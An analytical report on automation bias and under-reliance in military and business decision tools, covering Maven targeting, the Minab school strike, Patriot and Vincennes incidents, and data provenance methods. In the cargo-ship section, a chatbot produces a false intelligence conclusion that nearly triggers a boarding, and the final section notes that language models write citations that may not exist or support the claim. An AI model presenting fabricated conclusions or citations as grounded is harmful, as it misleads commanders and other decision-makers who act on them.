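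Zara changed the tool's display twice. In 2011 it began showing managers their revenue relative to the original value of their stock, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week a year earlier. Franchise managers then followed the tool about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers in own-store countries.

Zara changed every manager's display at the same time, so something else that affected only the franchises could have contributed. The rate of following the tool rose by about 15 points among the franchise managers who had previously followed it least, and fell by about 5 among those who had followed it most. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average on their own.

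People may also resist a tool less if it uses what they know. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports an experiment with a drinks vending-machine business. Workers were reluctant to take an algorithm's advice about which products to sell, but became more willing when it incorporated their own forecasts. They had good reason to change their minds if those forecasts contained local knowledge, such as news that a factory was about to close, but otherwise they may simply have liked advice that agreed with them.

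### Records kept outside the official system

American military staffs do a lot of their planning in ordinary office software. At nearly every command Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco visited or spoke with, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system behind its targeting. An outsider who saw a headquarters full of private spreadsheets might think the staff were refusing to use their planning tools.

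Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the main obstacle is access to data. They describe a tool that has to schedule an attack with four missiles that only qualified crews may fire. It finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but the pilots' qualifications are in the squadron's own files, so the tool can't determine whether they may fly the mission unless someone asks the squadron. A planner is right to hold back the tool's schedule and telephone the squadron.

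The data stay in local files partly because their owners worry that other people will misunderstand the figures or find mistakes in them. The Pentagon has been telling units to share data for about 20 years, and it now circulates intelligence and the positions of its own forces much faster than before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see much less progress on the mundane facts that a resupply plan depends on, such as ammunition stocks, available trucks and drivers, and which aircraft are fit to fly.

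The F-35 fighter's official logistics system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), was supposed to track each aircraft's parts and maintenance. In 2020 the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the system's electronic records of parts were often wrong, corrupt or missing, so maintenance crews collected and tracked by hand information that ALIS should have captured. The software sometimes indicated that an aircraft should stay on the ground when the crew knew that the part in question was sound and correctly fitted, and squadron leaders sometimes decided to fly it anyway.

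A missing record doesn't make a part unsafe, so a crew that could confirm the part's condition had better information than ALIS contained, and overriding the system was reasonable. But a squadron that gets used to dismissing these warnings may eventually dismiss a correct one, as Parasuraman and Riley's work on false alarms would predict.

Separate records can also make the official system worse. If a clerk updates the squadron's spreadsheet immediately but the official record only on Fridays, the official record can be almost a week out of date. The next person who notices this has a good reason to start another spreadsheet. A planner at a distant headquarters, who sees only the official record, may trust it and plan with outdated data.

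Keeping a private record is therefore a sign of distrust, but it counts as under-reliance only if the official data were good enough to use. An auditor could check this by picking 100 parts at random and comparing both records with the parts themselves. If the official record is right for 70 parts and the spreadsheet for 95, the spreadsheet is worth keeping. If both are right for 95, the squadron is probably wasting its time, unless the spreadsheet is right where the official record is wrong.

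### Pressing "accept" in Maven

The best-known account of over-reliance on the Maven Smart System comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book about Project Maven. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises her description of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on the screen, though he could see little about why the software had flagged them.

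According to the same summary, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and about 5,000 afterwards. Manson thinks this speed is eroding people's ability to check the results. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts had to review 5,000 targets a day, they would have just under three minutes for each. This rough calculation supports Manson's concern only as an illustration, because the staffing and target figures come from different settings and the software may process many targets that nobody needs to review.

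We can't tell from the targeter's story whether he showed automation bias, because we don't know how many of the targets he accepted were wrong or whether he had other evidence about them. We also don't know what "accept" did. Accepting targets one after another without understanding them would be alarming if "accept" approved a strike, but quick acceptance might be sensible if it sent a possible target to an analyst who then examined it properly.

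The targeter's change of mind is also ambiguous. When the XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020, the test "did not go especially well", as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put it, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. An early user would have been right to doubt it and might later have been right to trust it more. A commander should worry that the targeter could see so little of the reasons behind each target, because he had no good way to tell which targets were wrong, however accurate the system had become on average.

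### The trial at Nellis

In the trial at Nellis Air Force Base, 97% of the military planning software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. The software took under a minute, while the human planners took about 19 minutes. Given these results, a planner who discarded the software's plan and started again would usually be making a mistake.

But the vendor had cleaned the data for the software, which, according to War on the Rocks, included putting it into a consistent format and translating written material. The time of "under a minute" doesn't include that work. If the human planners worked from the original material, part of the gap between 97% and 48% is due to the cleaned data rather than the software.

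Ordinary headquarters have to plan with the kind of data that the F-35 crews and the ammunition planners had. Suppose a plan depends on 20 facts, such as fuel stocks and runway conditions, and fails if any of them is wrong. If each fact has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 20 will be right about 82% of the time, and the software's 97% falls to about 79%. If the chance is 5%, it falls to about 35%. The software would drop below the human planners' 48% once the chance of error per fact exceeded about 3.5%.

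This calculation is biased against the software, because bad data would also hurt human planners and many plans can survive a wrong fact. But an experienced officer might notice that a fuel figure is impossible or that a road on the map washed away last spring. The people at Nellis did some of this checking even with clean data. War on the Rocks reports that experienced operators had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the software's options unworkable.

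So the same decision could be right in one place and wrong in another. Rejecting a plan without a specific objection would probably be under-reliance if the plan was built from checked data. Accepting a plan built from last week's stock reports because the software scored 97% at Nellis would risk over-reliance.

### How far to trust logs, audits and interviews

The forecasting study is the strongest evidence here on whether overrides help, because it includes thousands of decisions and the actual result of each. The experiments at the car parts retailer and Alibaba are nearly as strong. They cover fewer kinds of decision, but random assignment makes it much easier to identify what caused the difference. Zara's log reliably records how often managers departed from the tool, but not which departures were mistakes.

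Even a complete log usually records what a person did but not why, so a packer who spotted a real problem looks the same as one who was in a hurry. It also misses anything that happens outside the software. If a maintenance crew enters the required data in the official system but makes its decisions from a spreadsheet, the log may show perfect compliance.

Auditors can find that spreadsheet because they visit the unit and ask people how they work. The ALIS auditors could therefore learn why crews set the system aside, which a log of clicks would not have shown. But users' reports from a handful of bases can show only that a problem exists, not what share of the warnings were false or what share of the overrides were right. The auditors also found that the Pentagon had no process for measuring how problems with ALIS affected the fleet's readiness, so it couldn't supply those numbers either.

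Interviews can reveal things that logs and audits would miss, such as the targeter's gradual change from doubt to routine acceptance. Manson had unusual access. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she describes seeing an unclassified demonstration at the XVIII Airborne Corps in about 2023, and later speaking every Friday for a year with Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who had led the project. She wanted concrete examples of what the AI delivered because she felt the public debate lacked them. Her account is good evidence that at least one user worked this way, but it can't show how many others did, and people who agree to talk to a reporter may not be typical.

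Armed forces could collect better evidence without much new technology. Artillery units already report the ammunition they expect to need over the next one to three days, and they later know how much they fired. If a headquarters stored the software's forecast, the officer's change to it and the amount fired, it could repeat the forecasting study with its own staff. It would then learn whether its officers should adjust forecasts more or less, and in which direction. Units sometimes fire less because they have run short, so the headquarters would also need to record shortages.

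Targeting is harder because correct targets are harder to count afterwards than shells. Independent analysts could re-examine a random sample of accepted targets, with more time and without knowing the software's conclusions. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. If users accepted 5,000 targets a day, that could still mean almost 50 wrong ones a day.

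## Incidents in military operations

Outsiders can usually examine a military decision closely only after something has gone badly wrong. Two of the five cases, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the Patriot missile incidents of 2003, involved crews deciding quickly whether to fire at something on a radar screen. These were engagement decisions, so nobody was reviewing a proposed plan. The other three cases are a bombed embassy, a bombed school and a cargo ship that American forces nearly boarded. Each began with wrong information that people then built into a plan.

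### USS Vincennes, 1988

During the Iran–Iraq war, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides missiles to hit them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET report (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), summarises later analysis, which found that Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft. But the crew reported a descending military aircraft, which seemed to justify firing.

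Kahn and colleagues introduce the case as an example of bias against automation, but they describe it more cautiously, writing that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". A sailor who reads "climbing" and doesn't believe it has rejected the system's output, while one who misreads it or never looks hasn't judged the system at all. Both count as under-reliance because a correct output went unused, but they need different remedies. Evidence that Aegis is reliable might persuade the first sailor but wouldn't help the second, who needs a clearer display or fewer things to attend to at once.

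The crew had reason to expect an attack, which makes it plausible that they misread an ambiguous contact as hostile. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

The radar data were current, so stale information wasn't the problem. However, a crew can tell that an aircraft is climbing only by comparing successive altitudes or having software compare them. How easily the crew could see the earlier altitudes therefore matters a good deal, but the CSET account doesn't describe the display.

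### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

During the Kosovo war, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. They were aiming for a Yugoslav military supply agency but had the wrong location for it. The databases that should have exposed the mistake didn't have the embassy's current address.

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave the official explanation. TRT World reports that he told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort", but that it had suffered because the agency's workforce was spread thin.

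A planner who checked the coordinates against those databases would have found no embassy there and might reasonably have felt reassured. This resembles an error of omission, since nothing raised an alarm, but calling it over-reliance is harsh if the planner had no better record to consult. Checking a second database would have helped only if somebody had updated it separately, since three databases that all copy an old address are no better evidence than one.

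Tenet's remark doesn't establish whether planners could see how old the entries were. Dates might not have helped much anyway, because the crucial fact had no entry. To warn planners that a building might be missing, the database would have to show when somebody last surveyed the street.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Kahn and colleagues describe three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq involving Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In one, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system, so the incident offers little evidence about how Patriot crews respond to their own screens. In the other two, the Patriot system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

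In some of these incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified aircraft, which is an error of commission. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, found a series of human and machine failures, and faulted the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Patriot identifies an aircraft from its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer. The CSET account doesn't describe how much of this information the operators could see when they confirmed the engagements.

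Kahn and colleagues use the case to argue that an organisation can create automation bias through its rules and training. Their comparison works because the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can do nearly the same things:

| Function | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Crew judge each radar track from its location, speed, IFF reply and emissions | Same |
| Automatic identification | Crew can switch on several separate sets of rules, together or individually | A single automatic mode |
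| Recommended engagement | System picks out threats and crew fire | Same, with the threats ranked |
| Automatic engagement | System fires unless someone stops it | Same |

The two services used these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of "rote drills" and gave too little practice in judgment. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. According to the CSET report, operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

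In Navy crews, by contrast, several qualified sailors worked on identifying each track, and they could do this by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and put the responsibility on the crew.

The contrast is plausible, but two services and a few disasters can't show how much of the difference came from training. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it's weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

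The Army's rule may have been sensible for ballistic missiles but dangerous for aircraft. If a crew has only a few seconds and the system is nearly always right about missiles, following it is the best they can do. But if the system labels an aircraft as a missile, the crew will apply the missile rule to it. In Lee and See's terms, the guidance encouraged trust with too little functional specificity.

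The Navy's emphasis on people also had risks. The 1991 manual instructed crews who couldn't get a correct IFF reply to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. Suppose 200 aircraft pass a ship and one is hostile. If faulty equipment stops 2% of the other 199 from replying correctly, about four harmless aircraft will fail the test along with the hostile one. Treating every aircraft that fails as an enemy would be wrong about 80% of the time.

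A later case also complicates the idea that the Navy trusts its systems too little. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet after someone misidentified friendly aircraft as anti-ship missiles. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the mistake. The account doesn't establish what the ship's system displayed, so the incident could be over-reliance, under-reliance or neither.

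### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up and three public entrances opened. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to the armed forces, still labelled it as part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to the preliminary findings, officers at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East,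 had used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates.

At least one American analyst had spotted the change and, in 2019, recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

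Old imagery may explain less than press accounts suggest. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The Los Angeles Times describes a commercial satellite image from 2018 that already shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. If both descriptions are right, even the old imagery was recent enough to show a school, but someone still had to check it against the label.

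The early accounts left open whether the Maven Smart System had any part in choosing the school. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the site had been entered into Maven with the wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and had come out as a recommended target for the first day. So the school was already misclassified in the data Maven received, and Maven didn't introduce the error. The officials didn't make clear whether the software's ranking or a person's choice moved the school up the list.

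The same officials said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the data that go into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also says no evidence shows Maven was to blame for the strike.

If the officials are right, this is the clearest error of omission among the five cases. The staff took the lack of a warning to mean the data were sound, although the system may never have checked for that kind of problem. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Because the function gives staff a better reason to expect warnings, they may be even less likely to notice a problem it misses.

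Other accounts suggest that people did get warnings. *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) recounts a July CNN report that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and that officials ignored them for "expediency". CNN relied on three unnamed sources.

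These two accounts seem to conflict, since staff who were waiting for Maven to flag old data should have noticed the alerts. They could both be true if the platform with the alerts was not Maven, or if senior officials dismissed the alerts before the targets reached the staff who trusted Maven. Showing the age of the data might have helped staff who didn't know it, but would have done little to stop a commander who knew the data was old and went ahead.

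It also matters whether the warnings singled out the school. Both retellings describe them as warnings about the target list in general. In a hypothetical case where 20 analysts have 1,000 targets to re-check and each target takes 30 minutes, re-checking the whole list would take each analyst 25 hours. If the warnings identified the 100 entries most likely to have changed, re-checking those would take two and a half hours. A commander under orders to attack quickly could more easily refuse a request to re-check the whole list than a request to re-check those 100 entries.

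The orders left little time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and according to the Los Angeles Times, Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from those teams reviewed the site. Such a review was customary but not required, and it might not have caught the error. Target vetting, another optional step, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it's unclear whether anyone requested it.

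Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said commands have no excuse for failing to verify their intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. Tenet had made a similar complaint about staffing 27 years earlier.

The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation into the deadly strike on an Iranian school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the formal investigation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By mid-October the report was nearly complete, but officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said only that the investigation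 was continuing.

The main published official finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September that the United States had not done all it could to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made much the same argument in March about the duty to take precautions. That duty applies however a target gets onto the list, so finding a breach doesn't establish how much Maven contributed.

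### The Chinese cargo ship, 2026

The incident at sea happened that spring, during the same war. CNN reported it on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it.

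Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the number of sources for each part of CNN's story. Four people said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The article names none of the sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions.

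The claim began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst didn't notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate.

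Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that a chatbot had produced the conclusion, and halted the operation. One source called the report "entirely false", although CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying.

The analyst over-relied on the chatbot. It is harder to say that the commanders did, because they apparently didn't know they were relying on one. They trusted the report as they would normally trust an analyst's work. Trusting analysts in general may have been reasonable if analysts had earned it, but the chatbot had written this report.

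The second use of AI didn't create the mistake, but it removed a sign that the claims might be unchecked. A chatbot's answer is recognizable when pasted into an email, whereas a standard report suggests that somebody has compared the claims with the evidence. Until recently, writing one took enough work that somebody often had. Writing the report without AI might also have made the analyst go through the claims one at a time, much as sketching a route made the pilots in Layton and colleagues' study think about each leg.

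Suppose a headquarters receives 100 reports that all look alike. Analysts wrote 90 of them, and 5% of those are wrong. The other ten repeat a chatbot's conclusions, and 30% of those are wrong. A reader who can't tell the two kinds apart should give every report a 7.5% chance of being wrong. If the reports showed their origin, the reader could check only the ten based on the chatbot and find three of the expected 7.5 errors, or 40%, with a tenth of the work of checking all 100.

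A label that reads only "AI-assisted" would be less useful, because the reader needs to know whether the software supplied the conclusion or the formatting. Many analysts may use AI just to fix the layout of conclusions they reached themselves, and if the label covered those reports too, it would soon appear on nearly every report.

Clearer rules might also help. Several American officials told CNN there was no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. Several sources also said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Another possible reason for the analyst's mistake is pressure to produce and share information faster, which some intelligence officials blamed, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered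 US-China war*.

### Bad data and bad reliance

Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three American senators, in a letter demanding investigations, described the Minab strike as involving an AI targeting platform "relying on outdated geospatial data". That description combines two failures that could happen separately. The first was the outdated label that marked the school as a military building, which a planner using a paper map and the same database would also have inherited. The second was the expectation that Maven would catch such errors, which came from using the tool.

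One way to separate the two is to imagine correcting only the data, or only what people did with the data they had:

| Case | If the data or output had been right | If people had relied on it appropriately |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | It was already right | The crew would probably have held fire |
| Belgrade | The databases would have exposed the mistake | They would have needed another source to find the error |
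| Patriot | The crews would have had no false target to confirm | They might have held fire, if the display gave them grounds for doubt |
| Minab | The school would probably not have been on the list | Re-checking could have caught it |
| Cargo ship | There would have been no false report | The analyst could have caught it before sending the report |

In three of the cases in the table, better data or better-judged reliance would each probably or possibly have prevented the harm, so it makes little sense to call either one the "real" cause. Correcting the data is usually more dependable, because it doesn't require anyone to notice anything. But no armed force can keep every record current, and some facts change after the last check.

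The error in the cargo ship case arose at a different stage from the one at Minab. As far as the press accounts show, the intelligence about the ship may have been accurate, and the chatbot drew the wrong conclusion from it. A more up-to-date database would not have prevented that. At Minab the database entry itself was wrong, so tracing the recommendation back to the official record would have led to the same mistake. To catch the error, the planner would have needed the entry's age, a recent picture or the analyst's note from 2019.

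### What incidents leave out

The importance of the 2019 note about Minab is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, when the note was one remark among an unknown number. If analysts had left 2,000 such remarks and 20 of them concerned sites that had become civilian, a person reading one at random would have had a 1% chance of finding something that serious. This is a fair defence of a planner who didn't search through old remarks, but the system is harder to defend because software could have matched the remarks to the target list.

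Disasters are also a biased sample of mistakes. One known school among more than 1,000 first-day targets gives a minimum error rate of about 0.1%. The same mistake, an outdated label, might never become public if the target were an empty warehouse. Under-reliance rarely leaves an incident to investigate. The Vincennes case is unusual because ignoring a correct output led to a missile launch.

Secrecy makes even the public cases difficult to judge. The people who described the Minab investigation may know a great deal, but readers can't check their documents or motives. The command, the company and the intelligence agency would each look better if the fault lay elsewhere. Counting every article as an independent confirmation would also repeat the mistake of checking one copy of a database against another, because several of them share a source. Reed and The New Arab both retell CNN's July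 story, while the Hindustan Times and The Straits Times attribute to Bloomberg the findings that also appear in the Los Angeles Times. Several accounts of the cargo ship come from a single CNN article.

Finally, nobody has published a count of the occasions when operators relied on these systems appropriately, so the incidents alone cannot give a rate of over-reliance. The 2003 Patriot losses included two misclassified aircraft. If operators confirmed both engagements and saw no other wrong identifications, their over-reliance rate was 100%. The same two losses would give a rate of 1% if operators had also rejected 198 other wrong identifications.

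## Showing where a plan's information came from

In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, officials learned only at the last minute that the intelligence came from a chatbot. A planning tool could reveal such a source from the start by recording where every fact it uses came from and showing that record next to the plan. Engineers know how to build such a record, but there is much less evidence that planners make better decisions when they have one.

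### A common format for provenance

Military plans draw on many separate computer systems, so a provenance record is of little use if only one of them can read it. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, offers a general format into which different systems can translate their own records.

The format has three basic parts. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software. Named links connect the three. For the bridge that an engineer patrol inspected on Monday morning, they would look like this:

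| Link | What it records for the bridge |
|---|---|
| *wasAssociatedWith* | The patrol carried out the inspection |
| *wasGeneratedBy* | The inspection produced the radio report |
| *wasAttributedTo* | The patrol is responsible for the radio report |
| *used* | The clerk's data entry drew on the radio report |
| *wasDerivedFrom* | The map entry "passable" comes from the radio report |
| *actedOnBehalfOf* | The clerk was working for the logistics staff |

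The derivation link is the most useful one for a planner and the hardest to get right. An activity can use one entity and produce another without the first affecting the second. W3C's example is an artist who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. A planning tool might load ten weather reports and choose a route using only one of them. If the software logs everything it loaded as a source, the route will seem to have ten times the support it has. W3C doesn't specify when a derivation exists, so the tool's developers have to decide.

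PROV also treats a plan as an entity, because plans change and people may need to know where a plan came from. But a complete record can still lead to a false claim, so somebody has to judge how good the source is. If the patrol inspected the wrong bridge, the map would be wrong even though every link in the table was accurate.

### Grading the source and the information

Intelligence staffs have a long-standing method for showing where information came from. STANAG 2511, a NATO agreement from 2003, gives each piece of information a letter for its source and a number for its content. Valentina Dragos posted the agreement's definitions online.

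| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 are easy to misread as the worst marks. F only means nobody has used the source before, so a first report from an excellent informant would get an F. Graders are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, so a report gets an E1 if its source has a bad record but another source confirms what it claims. In practice, graders often give matching marks such as A1 or B2, and the second mark then adds little to the first.

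The definitions of these grades contain no percentages, so one officer might take "usually reliable" to mean right 60% of the time and another 90%. A programmer who wants a tool to calculate with the grades has to invent a figure.

The credibility scale also favours information already on file. Under the 2003 wording, a report that "positively contradicts previously reported information" should get a 5. Read literally, this would give a 5 to the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab, which was correct but contradicted the official database. Grades therefore need dates, so that readers can see when a contradictory report is an update.

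A grader can give information a 1 only if they are certain it comes from a different source than the existing reports. Otherwise it can get at most a 2, however many reports agree. The rule is sensible, but nobody can apply it without knowing where the earlier reports came from.

### When two reports are really one

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that an enemy unit has moved into a village. That is the same as odds of 1 to 4. A report then arrives that the unit is there. Reports like this are four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 4. To update the odds, the planner multiplies them by this ratio:

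1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds, which is 50%

If a second, independent report of the same quality arrives, the planner multiplies again:

1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%

But if the second report only repeats the first, the chance stays at 50%, and a planner who mistakes the copy for independent confirmation will put it at 80%. If there are three reports in all, and the planner takes the copies as independent, that figure rises to 94%.

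Ordinary reporting procedures can produce such copies. The US Army manual *FM 2-22.3 Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006) describes a short format, the SALUTE report, for urgent information. The collecting team sends it at the same time to the unit it supports and to any other unit the information may affect. The supported unit's intelligence officer forwards it to the next headquarters and includes the information in the unit's own intelligence products. The team may later write a longer report that expands on the first. The higher headquarters could therefore receive three documents based on the same conversation with an informant, in different formats, from different offices and on different days.

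Even a suspicion that the second report is a copy should make a big difference to how much weight a planner gives it. Suppose an independent source would report the unit's presence 80% of the time if it were there and 20% of the time if it weren't, while a copy would appear in either case. If the planner thinks there's a 50% chance that the second report is a copy, its likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The chance that the unit is in the village is then 60%, which is closer to the 50% it would be if the report were certainly a copy than to the 80% it would be if the report were certainly independent.

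Secrecy makes it harder to see that two reports share a source. The Army manual requires at least a "Confidential" classification for the document that fully identifies an informant, and a planner usually has no need to know the name. A code number would be enough to show the shared source, but the manual's worksheet for screening detainees has spaces for four source numbers for the same person, including those from the capturing unit, the military police and military intelligence. Software that compared only these numbers could treat one detainee as several independent sources unless somebody had linked the numbers.

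### Withdrawing a source from a plan

The next step is to connect the sources to the parts of the plan that depend on them. Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, describe a planner that records these connections as it works. They started with SHOP3, existing software that breaks a large task into smaller ones until each is an action that somebody can carry out. Their version works as follows:

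1. Whenever the planner chooses an action, it stores what had to be true first, and which earlier action or information source made it true.
2. The software translates this into PROV. Planned actions become activities, the people or vehicles that will perform them become agents, and beliefs and information sources become entities.
3. The software works backwards from each action to find every combination of starting assumptions that would be enough to support it.
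4. The user can "refute" a source, a vehicle or a whole class of information. The software crosses out every combination that includes it, and an action with no combinations left has lost its support.

Friedman and colleagues write the last step as

*E*(*m*)/*N* = { *S* ∈ *E*(*m*) : *N* ∩ *S* = ∅ }

Here *m* is the action, *E*(*m*) is its list of sufficient combinations, and *N* is whatever the user has withdrawn. The result is the list of combinations *S* that contain nothing in *N*.

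In an invented example, a convoy has to deliver ammunition to two batteries across a river. Its plan uses a stock report from the depot, a patrol report about the bridge and an unloading site, and drone images of a ford and a forest track.

| Step | What it needs | Sufficient combinations of sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the ammunition | Stock report | Stock |
| 2. Cross the river | Step 1, and either the bridge (patrol) or the ford (drone) | Stock + patrol, or stock + drone |
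| 3. Supply the northern battery | Step 2 | Stock + patrol, or stock + drone |
| 4. Drive south on the forest track | Step 2, and a clear track (drone) | Stock + drone |
| 5. Unload at the southern battery | Step 4, and a safe site (patrol) | Stock + drone + patrol |

If the planner withdraws the patrol report, only step 5 loses its support, because the convoy can still use the ford. Withdrawing the drone images removes the support for steps 4 and 5, but the convoy can still cross the bridge and supply the northern battery. Withdrawing the stock report removes the support for the whole plan. A planner with time to check only one source should therefore probably check the stock report, although the bridge is the more obvious worry.

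Now suppose the patrol never reached the river and copied its whole report from the drone analyst's notes. The plan seems to have two ways across, but both depend on the drone images. If the images are wrong, steps 2 to 5 lose their support. The software can detect this only if the record includes the derivation link from the patrol report to the analyst's notes. If the record starts with the two finished reports, the reports will look independent.

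A step that has lost its support may still succeed. The bridge may be open even if the only report about it is worthless, so a planner who deletes every unsupported step could discard a good plan.

Friedman and colleagues' software also estimates how much confidence each step deserves. A step that needs several inputs gets the lowest confidence among them, while a step that needs only one of several alternatives gets the highest. Step 5 needs all three of its sources, so if the stock report has a confidence of 0.9, the patrol report 0.8 and the drone images 0.6, the step gets 0.6.

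This rule is simple, but its result can be much too high. If those figures are probabilities and errors in the three sources are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43%. Under the same assumptions, ten necessary sources that are each 90% reliable have about a 35% chance of all being right, but the rule gives 90%. Friedman and colleagues mention Bayesian methods as an alternative. Until a tool uses such a method, planners shouldn't read its figure as the chance that the step will work.

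The system explains only what is in the plan, so users can't learn from it why the planner left out another action or whether that action was possible. This would have been a serious gap in Layton and colleagues' flight experiment, where a provenance display could have traced the poor eastern route to a genuine forecast but couldn't have shown the pilots why the tool had left out the western one.

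Friedman and colleagues also found that the software can do the calculations for large plans, but can't display hundreds of connected items understandably unless it summarises or filters them. A plan for a day's air operations would easily exceed that number. They demonstrated the software on small examples and didn't test whether it helps users judge plans better.

### Recorded provenance and written citations

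SHOP3 stores a link because it has just used the fact. A language model's citation can look much the same on the screen, but the model writes it in the same way as the rest of its answer. The cited document may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support the claim but have had no part in producing it. In the last case, the citation can help someone check whether the claim is true, but not work out what the claim depends on, because withdrawing the document wouldn't show whether the model would have made the same claim anyway.

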